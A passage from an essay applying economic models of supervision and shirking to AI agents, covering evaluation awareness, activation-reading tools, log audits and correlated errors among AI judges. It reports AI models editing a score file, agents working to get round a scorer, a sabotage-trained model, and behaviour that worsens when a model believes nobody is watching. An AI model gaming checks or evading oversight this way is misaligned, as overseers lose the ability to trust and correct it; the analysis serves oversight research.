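where u is the value he places on his pay and v(a) is the burden of the work. An extra hour adds to his pay only if the foreman finds out about it. If he earns £15 an hour, q is 0.2 and he doesn't mind risk, an extra hour is worth £3 to him, and he stops when the next hour would bother him more than that.

An owner who watches everyone herself can't expand her firm far. Each new joiner leaves her less time for the others, so q falls and they all work less, but she still has to pay them enough to stay. To expand further, she must hire foremen, who dislike work as much as the joiners do and need watching too. We might expect the slack to multiply from layer to layer, as in Williamson's model.

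Suppose that a joiner who works the full week makes chairs worth £1,000 after materials. The owner can watch ten joiners closely enough that each works 80% of the week, at an average wage of £500. Each joiner then brings in a profit of £300, and the £3,000 total is three times what she could earn working alone. She now makes the ten joiners foremen, with the same pay and the same chance of being checked. They still work 80% of the week, so each can watch eight joiners as closely as she watched ten. She can repeat this step to add as many layers as she likes.

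| Layers below the owner | Foremen of all ranks | Joiners | Weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | £3,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 80 | £19,000 |
| 3 | 90 | 640 | £147,000 |
| 4 | 730 | 5,120 | £1,171,000 |

Every joiner still works 80% of the week, however many layers there are. A foreman's slack reduces the number of people he can watch, so the owner gives him fewer. Let a be the share of the week each person works, π the profit of the one-layer firm, and P the value of what a joiner makes in a full week. Each joiner who becomes a foreman stops making goods worth aP, and the new joiners under him bring in aπ. If π is greater than P, every added layer raises profit, and nothing in the model stops the firm from growing.

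Holmstrom and Tirole give a simpler version in which people either work or don't. As in the shirking example, the wage needed for honest work rises with the foreman's span, and here it equals the cost of a day's effort, say £20, times the number of joiners he watches. Suppose a joiner's daily output is worth £160. The foreman then does best with four joiners at £80 each, and the group brings in 4 × (160 − 80) = £320 after wages. A manager one level up does best with eight such foremen at £160 each, and the level above that with 32 managers at £640 each.

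Pay therefore rises steeply towards the top, although everyone has the same ability and finds the work equally unpleasant. Spans also widen towards the top, the reverse of what Keren and Levhari found. Adding a layer is worthwhile only if a new member's output is worth more than four times the cost of his effort. Otherwise he does better working alone, so the best firm has either one member or infinitely many. Holmstrom and Tirole find this unsatisfactory and warn that the result is very sensitive to how supervision works.

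### When workers can hear the foreman coming

Suppose now that the joiners always hear the foreman coming up the stairs, so they work while he is in the room and stop when he leaves. To get half a week's work out of each of ten joiners, foremen must watch for a total of five weeks. The foremen also work only while somebody watches them, so the layer above must watch them for five weeks, and so on up to the owner, who has only one week to give. However many layers there are, the joiners together do at most one week's work per week.

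When checks come as a surprise, a joiner also works when nobody is watching. In the table, one full week of watching yields eight weeks of work at the layer below, and each added layer multiplies the total by eight again. When joiners can see a check coming, an hour of watching yields only an hour of work, and adding layers leaves the total unchanged.

Calvo and Wellisz say only that, when employees know the inspection times, loss of control "may impose such a limit" on the size of the firm. Mookherjee explains that making inspections slightly unpredictable is enough to remove the limit. If an hour of supervision produces more than an hour of work from the level below, the firm can start to grow again, provided that the extra work covers the wages.

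He also reports variants in which the favourable result still holds. Samar Datta let the owner judge supervisors by the output of their workers, and Masatoshi Tsumagari let supervisors with overlapping groups check each other's reports. Neither found a limit under reasonable conditions. But the original model assumes that foremen report honestly, and Datta sketched an example in which secret deals between foremen and workers do limit the firm.

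Mookherjee disagrees with Goubko and Mishin about Qian's model. Goubko and Mishin describe a firm with no best size, whereas Mookherjee finds a limit when nobody can be induced to work the full week. The limit arises because each new employee's output depends directly on the effort of every manager above them. Mookherjee objects that the model never explains this dependence, since managers who only supervise should affect output only through the people they watch. AI managers also divide orders and condense reports, so even if inspection stopped every agent from slacking, the firm would still lose part of each order as agents pass it down.

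### What can an inspector read?

Employers can have four kinds of evidence about an AI agent that they seldom have about a person. The most complete is the log of its actions. An agent acts by asking ordinary software to run a command, open a file or send a message, and that software can record every request. The log shows what the agent did but not why. It is easy to store but can take days to read, and METR's three investigators had to leave most of the reading to an AI model. A log is also less reliable if the agent can reach it. One OpenAI agent took full control of its machine to change the clock, and it could presumably have edited a log stored there.

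Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act. This text can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, and another model can read it quickly. But an agent can leave out whatever matters most. To measure how often this happens, researchers need a second source to compare with the text.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, made such a comparison for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing or observing it. They studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They measured how each model's activations differed between the two prompts in 16 pairs, where one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and used this difference to sort real conversations from test questions. At the best layer of each model, this method had an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that the method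 rates a randomly chosen test question as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect sorting.

A judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. Across prompts, the activations correlated only weakly with the text, with a rank correlation below 0.19 at every layer. For four of the six models, the correlation was no higher than a random direction in the activations would give.

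Part of this mismatch was inevitable, because a score that is almost always zero can't correlate strongly with anything. The test questions also covered different subjects from the conversations, so the activations may partly have reflected the subject. But the two are linked, because when Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations of three of the models towards the "evaluator" side, those models wrote about tests more often. An inspector can therefore learn something when a model writes about a test, but can conclude very little if it doesn't.

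Written reasoning may also become less useful as models change. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, showed lower monitorability, meaning overseers could tell less about its conduct from what they could observe.

### Reading the activations

An inspector who doesn't trust the text can look at the activations. Until recently, inspectors mostly had to choose in advance what to look for, as Heidari and colleagues did. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) describes a tool that produces a readable list of words without requiring that choice.

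The tool, called the Jacobian lens, measures which words an internal state makes the model more likely to write, either now or later. Let h be the activations at one layer and one position in the text, and h′ the final activations at that position or a later one. The researchers calculated how a small change in h alters h′, and averaged the result over many positions in a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h′/∂h

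Multiplying the activations by J and converting the result into words gives a ranked list. Averaging picks out words the model is generally ready to use, even if it never writes them in this text.

The researchers also checked that the listed words affect the model's answers. They asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and the lens showed "spider" before the model answered 8. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. They call the set of such patterns the J-space. It holds only a few dozen concepts at once, and more than 90% of the model's internal activity takes place outside it. Without it, the model still wrote fluently but could solve hardly any problems that took several steps.

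During an audit before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed the word "manipulation" while the model typed the false values, which a supervisor would want to know. In another model, which researchers had trained to sabotage code, "secretly" and "fraud" appeared even at the start of replies to ordinary requests.

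These are selected cases, and Anthropic studied its own models. The cases show that the lens can reveal misconduct, but not how often it misses misconduct or raises a false alarm. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes the lens as capturing the underlying structure only approximately and incompletely. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, unless researchers extend it, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. Training can also change what the lens shows. When the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if interrupted, words such as "honest" appeared in the J-space and the model's behaviour improved. This was encouraging, but a developer who trains a model towards reassuring words will learn less from seeing them.

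A 1,000-token message in a model with 80 layers produces 80,000 ranked lists, so software has to search them for suspicious words. Inspection also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent an agent over the internet don't have. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this access too, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and adapt their behaviour.

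### Running the same moment again

An operator who has saved an AI agent's context, files and settings can restart it from that point as often as she likes, which a manager cannot do with a human employee. Repeated runs show how often the agent misbehaves in that situation, and changing one detail between runs can show why.

Anthropic did this with a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that the executive planning to shut it down is having an affair. The model never resorted to blackmail, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written a word. When the researchers switched off the internal patterns connected with recognising a test, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on recognising the test. Another, less worrying possibility is that switching off the patterns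 impaired the model's judgment in other ways.

Each replay requires a full run, and finding a rare fault can take many. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, an operator needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. She also needs access to the same model, which METR lacked in the Hugging Face case. Websites, customers and other agents will not repeat their original actions, so she has to simulate them, and the simulation may look like a test to the agent.

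An operator can make a replay more realistic by taking a real conversation and letting the model rewrite only the end. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rewriting up to nine messages. How much the result looked like a test still depended on which model had written the original conversation, and rewriting more messages did not reduce the effect. This should be less of a problem when the replay uses an agent's own saved work instead of another model's conversation.

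### Can agents tell when someone is watching?

A joiner works during unwatched hours because a surprise check could cost him wages. An AI agent has no wages to lose, so checks can affect its behaviour only through training. If developers score its behaviour in situations that it can distinguish from ordinary work, training may teach it to behave well only in those situations. An agent's ability to recognise that it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, is the closest equivalent to a joiner hearing the foreman approach.

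The possibility of a check can still affect what an agent does after training. The agents in the Hugging Face case had correct answers that they could have submitted at once, but held them back because they had concluded that a scorer would look into where the answers came from. No such check existed, but the possibility of one kept them from submitting false work. They then spent days trying to get round the check they expected.

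One measure of awareness is how often a model writes that it may be in a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run, which did not produce the version that customers use. The figures cover only what the model wrote, so it may have recognised more tests by the end or just mentioned them more often.

The starting figure is less certain than the final one. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a summary of a talk by Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, also gives 20.6% for experimental models, but attributes a starting rate of 1% to 2% to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The increase would then be a difference between two companies' models instead of a change within one run. The low starting rate is also hard to reconcile with another Apollo result, cited by Li and colleagues, that Claude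 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs designed to reveal scheming. The rate evidently depends heavily on the test.

Later figures vary just as widely. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic saw the rate rise from 20% to 80% while it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5. The trade site Forkast reported that Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about being tested in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a preliminary version of GPT-5.5. The drop could mean that Sol recognised fewer tests, or that it recognised them but mentioned it less often. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model wrote about being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

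Models can develop this ability without being trained for it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or overseen. In o3 and newer OpenAI models, such reasoning became more common during some training that aimed only at better performance. The increase appeared in tests of alignment and ability, and in games.

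Li and colleagues asked 12 models directly whether transcripts came from tests, instead of relying on what the models chose to write. The set contained 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts of real use. The researchers chose up to five questions per model from a pool of 20, because questions that worked well on one model could work badly on another. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models compared from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest scored highest.

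They treat these scores as an upper bound, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has verified. The scores also depend on the transcripts. All the models rated real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like, and in one experiment the writer's identity explained 11% of the variation in the ratings. Published conversations are only a rough substitute for a company's private traffic.

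Recognition can also be partial. On two sets of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never classified the transcripts as tests when asked about the motive behind them, but classified more than 89% of the same transcripts as tests when asked about their origin. An agent could recognise that a task came from a benchmark and still treat it as real work.

Whether models behave differently when they recognise a test matters more than how often they recognise one. According to the summary of Hobbhahn's talk, covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and decreased when they added it. Together with Anthropic's blackmail experiment, this suggests that some current models meet Calvo and Wellisz's unfavourable condition at least in part. These experiments used staged situations, so they don't show how much worse the same models behave in ordinary work.

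### An illustration with agents that slack

A simple calculation with invented agents illustrates how much a partial ability to recognise checks could matter. Nobody has measured its inputs in a real hierarchy. Suppose agents are inclined to slack whenever they know nobody is watching. Somebody watches a fraction q of moments. An agent recognises an unwatched moment with probability d and never mistakes a watched moment for an unwatched one.

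The agent then works during the watched moments, q, and during the unwatched moments that it fails to recognise, (1 − q)(1 − d). Adding the two gives its fidelity:

α = 1 − d(1 − q)

If managers' slack damages the work of everyone below them, as in Williamson's and Qian's models, the losses multiply from layer to layer.

| Chance of recognising an unwatched moment (d) | α if 10% of moments are watched | After four layers | α if 50% of moments are watched | After four layers |
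|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.955 | 0.83 | 0.975 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |

When agents can't recognise unwatched moments at all, watching a tenth of the work is as good as watching all of it. When they recognise one in five (d = 0.2), only 45% of the owner's intention survives four layers. Increasing the watching from a tenth of the work to half raises that share to 66%. Making checks harder to anticipate, so that d falls to 0.05, raises it to 83% without any extra watching.

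The AUROC scores that Li and colleagues measured don't translate directly into d, because a cautious agent would slack only when it was almost certain that it was unwatched. Suppose the agent's impressions of watched and unwatched moments follow two bell curves of equal width, and it slacks by mistake in only 1% of watched moments. Scores of 0.76 and 0.89 then correspond to d = 0.09 and d = 0.28. If a tenth of moments were watched, α would be 0.92 for the lower score and 0.75 for the higher.

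This treats the ability to distinguish tests from real use, which Li and colleagues measured, as the ability to tell whether anyone is watching. Real use may be monitored too, so an agent that correctly concludes it is dealing with a real customer still doesn't know whether anyone will read the log.

### Does logging everything restore the favourable case?

If somebody watched every moment, q would be 1 and α would be 1 for any value of d. Software can record every moment, but a recorded moment counts as watched only if somebody reads the record. OpenAI's agents left a detailed record of their break-in, but it did not alert OpenAI in time.

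Complete logs also let the owner decide which parts to read after the agents have finished. If she chooses at random, an agent can't tell while it works which moments will go unread, because she hasn't chosen yet. In the illustration, d falls to zero, and reading a small share of the logs is enough. A foreman can't choose afterwards, because he has to be in the room while the joiner works. This kind of random audit lets the firm in Calvo and Wellisz's model grow without limit.

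Random inspections have to cover all kinds of work. A supervisor with little time to read will sensibly start with payments and deletions, but if she never reads routine jobs, agents can learn that nobody checks those. Reading even a few routine jobs at random would prevent that.

Her findings also have to change how the agents behave, for example through retraining. This is more efficient when the agents are copies of one model, because a fault found in one copy is evidence about all of them. If the copies complete 10,000 tasks a day and slack on 1% of them, a random sample of 500 logs will contain about five cases, and the operator can then retrain the model behind every copy. This works only for faults the reader can recognise. If retraining removes only the faults that readers notice, the logs will look cleaner while the other faults remain.

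Random log checks also happen after the agent has acted, so they come too late to stop it from deleting a database. For such actions, the owner needs either a check before they take effect or evidence about the agent from before she deploys it. This evidence comes mostly from tests, and the agent may recognise that it is being tested.

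## Does cheap copying buy reliability?

The simplest way to check an action before it takes effect is to ask for a second opinion. Human firms use second opinions sparingly because each one costs a wage. Suppose the furniture firm makes 100 chairs a day, ten of them faulty, and its inspector catches nine of the ten. A second inspector with the same skill would catch the remaining one on nine days out of ten. If a faulty chair costs the firm £100 in refunds and repairs, he would save it £90 a day on average, so he isn't worth hiring at £150 a day.

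A second copy of an AI inspector might cost £5 a day in computing. That would be a bargain if the copy also saved £90, but it can save money only by catching faults that the first copy misses. If both copies always miss the same faulty chairs, the second saves nothing.

### Chains, parallel approval and juries

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz compared two ways of screening proposals. In a hierarchy, a proposal passes up a chain and goes ahead only if everyone approves it. In what they called a polyarchy, one approval is enough, so a proposal that one person rejects can still succeed with another. The hierarchy rejects more bad proposals but also more good ones.

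Suppose that each reviewer approves 80% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones, and that reviewers make their mistakes independently.

| Rule | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer decides | 80% | 20% |
| All of three reviewers must approve | 51.2% | 0.8% |
| At least two of three must approve | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| One approval out of three is enough | 99.2% | 48.8% |

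The best rule depends on how harmful it is to approve a bad proposal compared with rejecting a good one. If half of all proposals are good, the majority rule does best as long as neither mistake is more than four times as harmful as the other. A firm that is about to delete a database should require unanimity, while one that is collecting ideas for new chairs needs only a single approval.

The majority rule is also the subject of the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its assumptions. The jurors are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, they choose between exactly two options, and they vote independently. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of error falls towards zero as the jury grows. With three jurors who are each right 80% of the time, the majority errs when two or three of them err:

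3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

A majority vote of five such jurors is wrong 5.8% of the time, a vote of nine 2.0%, and a vote of 25 about 0.04%. A human firm would have to pay nine wages to cut its error rate to a tenth, while an operator can start nine copies of an agent in seconds. If the theorem applied to copies, the operator could get the same reliability at very little cost.

Multiplying 0.2 by itself is valid only if jurors' errors are independent, meaning that the next juror is equally likely to be mistaken whether or not the first one is. If they have all read the same misleading document, they are much more likely to be mistaken together. When jurors always err on the same cases, a jury of any size is wrong 20% of the time.

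### A floor under the error rate

Most real panels fall between these extremes. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, model them by giving each judge a hidden score for each case, which measures how misleading the judge finds it. The score has a part that all the judges share, W, and a private part, ε:

score = √ρ·W + √(1 − ρ)·ε

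The shared part represents anything that misleads all the judges together, such as an ambiguous document or a false belief they all learned in training. Both parts follow the standard bell curve. The correlation ρ is the fraction of the variation that comes from the shared part. A judge decides correctly when the score is below Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the judge's accuracy and Φ(x) is the area under the bell curve to the left of x.

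As judges join the panel, their private parts increasingly cancel out. In an unlimited panel only the shared part matters, and the majority goes wrong when √ρ·W exceeds the cut-off. Dividing by √ρ gives the condition W > Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ, which has the probability

error floor = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

For judges who are right 80% of the time, the cut-off is 0.84. If ρ is 0.58, its square root is 0.76, so the majority errs whenever W exceeds 1.105. This happens 13.5% of the time, about two-thirds as often as a single judge errs.

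| Number of judges | Majority's error if mistakes are independent | Majority's error if ρ = 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 16.8% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 14.8% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 13.5% |

Adding two judges gives about half the improvement that adding any number could. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derived the same floor a few months earlier, and credit risk analysts use the same model.

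Shared errors do even more damage to a chain of approval. Three reviewers in a row let through 0.8% of bad proposals if their mistakes are independent, but 6.1% if their mistakes are correlated at ρ = 0.58. Unanimity can even be a warning sign. Li and Hai give an example with nine judges who err together more often on bad proposals than on good ones. Approval by all nine is then weaker evidence of quality than approval by only eight, because a likely cause of a unanimous vote is something misleading enough to fool everybody.

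### How often do AI models make the same mistakes?

The value of 0.58 comes from Li and Hai's own measurements. They asked 28 language models to approve or reject 1,557 items in four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking solutions to maths problems, reviewing short programs, and telling true answers from popular misconceptions. Twenty of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and the other eight included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each model voted on every item four times, once without randomness and three times with some, giving 174,384 votes.

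When the same model voted repeatedly, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. Taking the majority of three such votes lowered the average loss by only 0.001 compared with a single vote. This loss is the share of good items rejected plus a weighted share of bad items accepted. Open-weight models from different families had average correlations of about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones, but individual pairs varied widely. For judges who are right 80% of the time, the middle 90% of pairs imply floors between 21% and 90% of a single judge's error.

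The models gave one-word verdicts with reasoning switched off, so repeated votes had little chance to differ. With reasoning on, the correlation between repeated votes on bad claims in the fact-checking task fell from 1.00 to 0.80 (interval 0.60 to 0.98, based on four models). Reasoning also seemed to make the open-weight models less alike, but it had no clear effect on the leading ones.

Other researchers usually report the plain correlation between errors, which is lower than Li and Hai's ρ. For judges who are right 80% of the time, a ρ of 0.58 corresponds to a plain correlation of 0.35. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average plain correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Given how often those models erred, that is about 0.59 on Li and Hai's scale, so the two studies agree closely.

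Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effective votes. If k judges have an average plain correlation r, they carry about as much information as

k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. For Kohli's panel this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, and no number of similar judges could raise it above 1/0.39, or 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, where independent votes would have made them right almost always. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one dataset and better on the other two. Smarter ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers.

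### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

The evidence suggests that models' errors become more alike as the models improve, so improvement alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies.

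Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone. They also counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement, unlike a plain correlation of errors. Among 130 models, similarity rose with ability.

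Developers have replaced the models in both studies, but newer ones show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a plain correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models. The three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and their majority was right 93.3% of the time, hardly more than the best of them alone.

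Part of this convergence may come from faulty answer keys. When the key is wrong, every judge who answers correctly is scored as making the same mistake. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong and judges err independently on 5% of items, they will appear to err on 7.7% of items, with a correlation of about 0.33. The better the judges, the larger the share of their apparent errors that comes from the key. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random errors to the key made little difference, but their judges were wrong more than a third of the time, and key errors should matter least for such inaccurate judges.

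Shared mistakes also distort the grades that models give one another. An AI judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason, and underrated more accurate ones, whose correct answers they sometimes rejected. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others and found that each judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after allowing for accuracy. An AI foreman could therefore be lenient towards a similar agent without colluding with it, because it would make the same mistakes.

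### Forecasts and Colombian law

Similar results come from outside the usual tests. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, collected forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions whose outcomes are now known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro contrasts with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. All three models tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen.

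The 0.77 correlation makes the models look more alike than they are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1). Two forecasters who always say roughly 50%, with small unrelated variations, would both be about 50 points too high when the event doesn't happen and about 50 points too low when it does. Their errors would be almost perfectly correlated even though they share no particular misconception. All three models are also out of date.

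*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to shared errors, but their vote also gave equal weight to the weakest models, which were right less than 60% of the time. The vote still beat the average model, which scored about 75%.

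They also report that, for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and conclude that the group "knows" nearly all the answers. But with four options per question, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time. The study also includes a question with a faulty answer key. It was about a tax penalty, one option read "thirty percent (10%)", and 14 of the 15 models missed it.

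### Programs that failed together

Engineers ran into this problem long before language models. To make critical software more reliable, some proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then taking a vote among the programs' outputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions would fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a missile-defence system from one specification. Most versions rarely failed, but two or more failed together on 1,255 of a million test inputs, far more than independence predicts, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

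The programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem without copying from each other. Voting among such versions can still help, but nobody can calculate how much by multiplying their failure rates.

Copies of one program are less independent still. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after its main and backup navigation units, which ran the same software, failed on the same calculation within a fraction of a second of each other. The backup would have helped if a component had broken, but it couldn't protect against a mistake in the program that both units ran.

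### Which second opinions are worth having?

A second check can be fairly crude as long as it makes different mistakes. If a reviewer approves 20% of bad proposals, and a second reviewer of the same quality must also approve them, 9.7% get through when the two have a ρ of 0.58. Replacing the second reviewer with a check that catches only 60% of bad proposals, but whose misses are independent of the first reviewer's, lowers this to 8%. A second vote from the same model may let close to 20% through.

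Choosing a second reviewer from a different developer seems to do little to make the reviewers' mistakes differ. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found that models agreed on errors 43.9% of the time when they descended from different base models and 42.0% when they shared one. Li and Hai also found no clear difference between families. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, but only by two to seven percentage points.

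The likely reasons are that developers train on much of the same text and use similar methods, though none of these studies isolates the cause. The studies also measure mistakes on test questions, so their correlations don't show whether models from different developers would share a tendency to let cheating through. If training has given one developer's models that tendency, a reviewer from another company might not have it.

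Adding weak models to a panel of strong ones can make its votes more independent, but a few strong models alone may still be more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three best models alone reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, where the leading models had little advantage, the mixed panel did best.

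Reviewers can also be given different inputs. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model to identify members of the public in recordings of city council meetings, and gave it three versions of the input, which differed in the examples or in the part of the surrounding discussion they included. The model was right 84.7% to 86.7% of the time on the individual versions, and the majority answer was right 87.7% of the time. If the errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time, so varying the input achieved roughly an eighth of the possible gain over the best version.

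These inputs were still variations on the same recording. A reviewer with separate evidence should do better. When GPT-5 mistook a new novel for an old song, another copy that read only its instruction would probably have approved it. A copy that looked up the other titles on the list might have noticed that they were all books.

Giving copies different roles, such as author and critic, changes less than one might hope if they see the same material. Hossain and colleagues phrased the judging task in two ways and found that judges given the same phrasing were no more alike than judges given different phrasings. Kohli's estimate hardly changed across three prompts. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges, no debate between models beat its strongest participant, and the best jury of three beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points. A role is more useful when it makes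 the agent do something different, such as write tests for another agent's program.

Tests, compilers and proof checkers provide a different kind of second opinion, because their results don't depend on how plausible the work looks. Li and Hai created the faulty programs in their code-review task by changing one detail in each and confirming that the program then failed an official test. Running the tests would therefore have caught all 157, while the models, which only read the code, missed many. But a formal check covers only what somebody thought to specify, and an agent that cheats on tests can pass it.

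Human reviewers probably share fewer mistakes with models than models share with each other. Kohli reports 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human annotators on the three datasets, against 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. The comparison favours people because the correct answer was the one most of 100 annotators chose, so most people could never be wrong at once. Human errors are also related to model errors, since models learn from what people write. In Spiro's data, human forecasts made before ChatGPT appeared tended to be too high or too low on the same topics as the models' later forecasts, although he could compare only five topics.

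People can review only a small part of the work, so the choice of cases matters. If a firm sent them only the cases on which its models disagree, they would miss the mistakes that all the models share. In Kohli's main dataset, the panel was unanimous and wrong on about 29 of 1,000 items. A random sample that includes unanimous decisions would reveal such errors.

The same sample can show how many approvals to require. When Li and Hai set that number according to how serious each of the two kinds of mistake was, the average loss was 13% lower than with a simple majority. Also accounting for the measured correlations brought the total reduction to 16%.

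### When more copies do help

Copying works well against random errors. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) points out that when one fixed model answers the same question repeatedly under the same settings, its answers are independent draws with a fixed chance of being right. This is compatible with the near-perfect correlations Li and Hai measured across many questions, because the chance of being right varies from question to question.

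Two models that are each right 80% of the time can gain different amounts from copying. If each copy of the first independently has an 80% chance of being right on every question, a majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time, and the error rate approaches zero as more copies vote. If the second is always right on 80% of questions and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the rest, a thousand copies do no better than one. A vote among copies converges on the answer the model gives most often, whether or not that answer is right.

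The one-word verdicts in Li and Hai's study came mostly from consistent models. Longer work may contain more random slips, since Hägele and colleagues found that when models reasoned for longer, a larger share of their errors came from variance. Repeating a long calculation and comparing the results could therefore be more useful than repeating a quick verdict.

Copies also help when many of them can search for a solution and a reliable test can recognise it. A single success is then enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

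1 − (1 − s)^n

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of 20 copies succeeds 88% of the time, and at least one of 44 succeeds 99% of the time. A majority vote would be useless because nine out of ten attempts fail.

The formula requires s to be the same for every task. METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of tasks of a certain length and always failed another third. Extra attempts don't change the outcome on those tasks and help only with the remaining third, which suggests a smaller benefit than the formula predicts.

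The test also has to reject wrong attempts more reliably when correct ones are rarer. Suppose one attempt in a hundred is correct, and the test passes every correct attempt but also 5% of the wrong ones. Among 10,000 attempts, 100 correct and 495 wrong ones pass, so only 17% of the accepted work is right. Running a million attempts would produce more accepted work, but still only 17% of it would be right. The share would rise to 91% if the test passed only one wrong attempt in a thousand. Even then, the calculation assumes that the agents aren't trying to fool the test, whereas those in the Hugging Face incident shared what they learned about getting around the scorer.

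## What if the supervisor cannot understand the work?

Choosing well what a test checks for takes some understanding of the work. Williamson took this understanding for granted because he supposed that superiors are normally more competent than their subordinates. A furniture maker whose agents know more than she does about timber, glue and joints is in the opposite position. Later economists explained why a firm profits from putting ability at the top, and their reasons also show what she loses by knowing less than they do.

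### Why firms put ability at the top

In Luis Garicano's 2000 model, a hierarchy exists to save on learning. Teaching every worker to solve rare problems would be wasteful, so workers learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest to a foreman, who passes the hardest to someone who knows more. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou et al., 2025) builds on this model, in which the best span of control balances the benefits of specialised knowledge against the cost of communication.

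Suppose that each joiner meets one problem a day and can solve a share F of them, and that a foreman needs a fraction h of a day to deal with each question. One foreman can then serve

span = 1/(h(1 − F))

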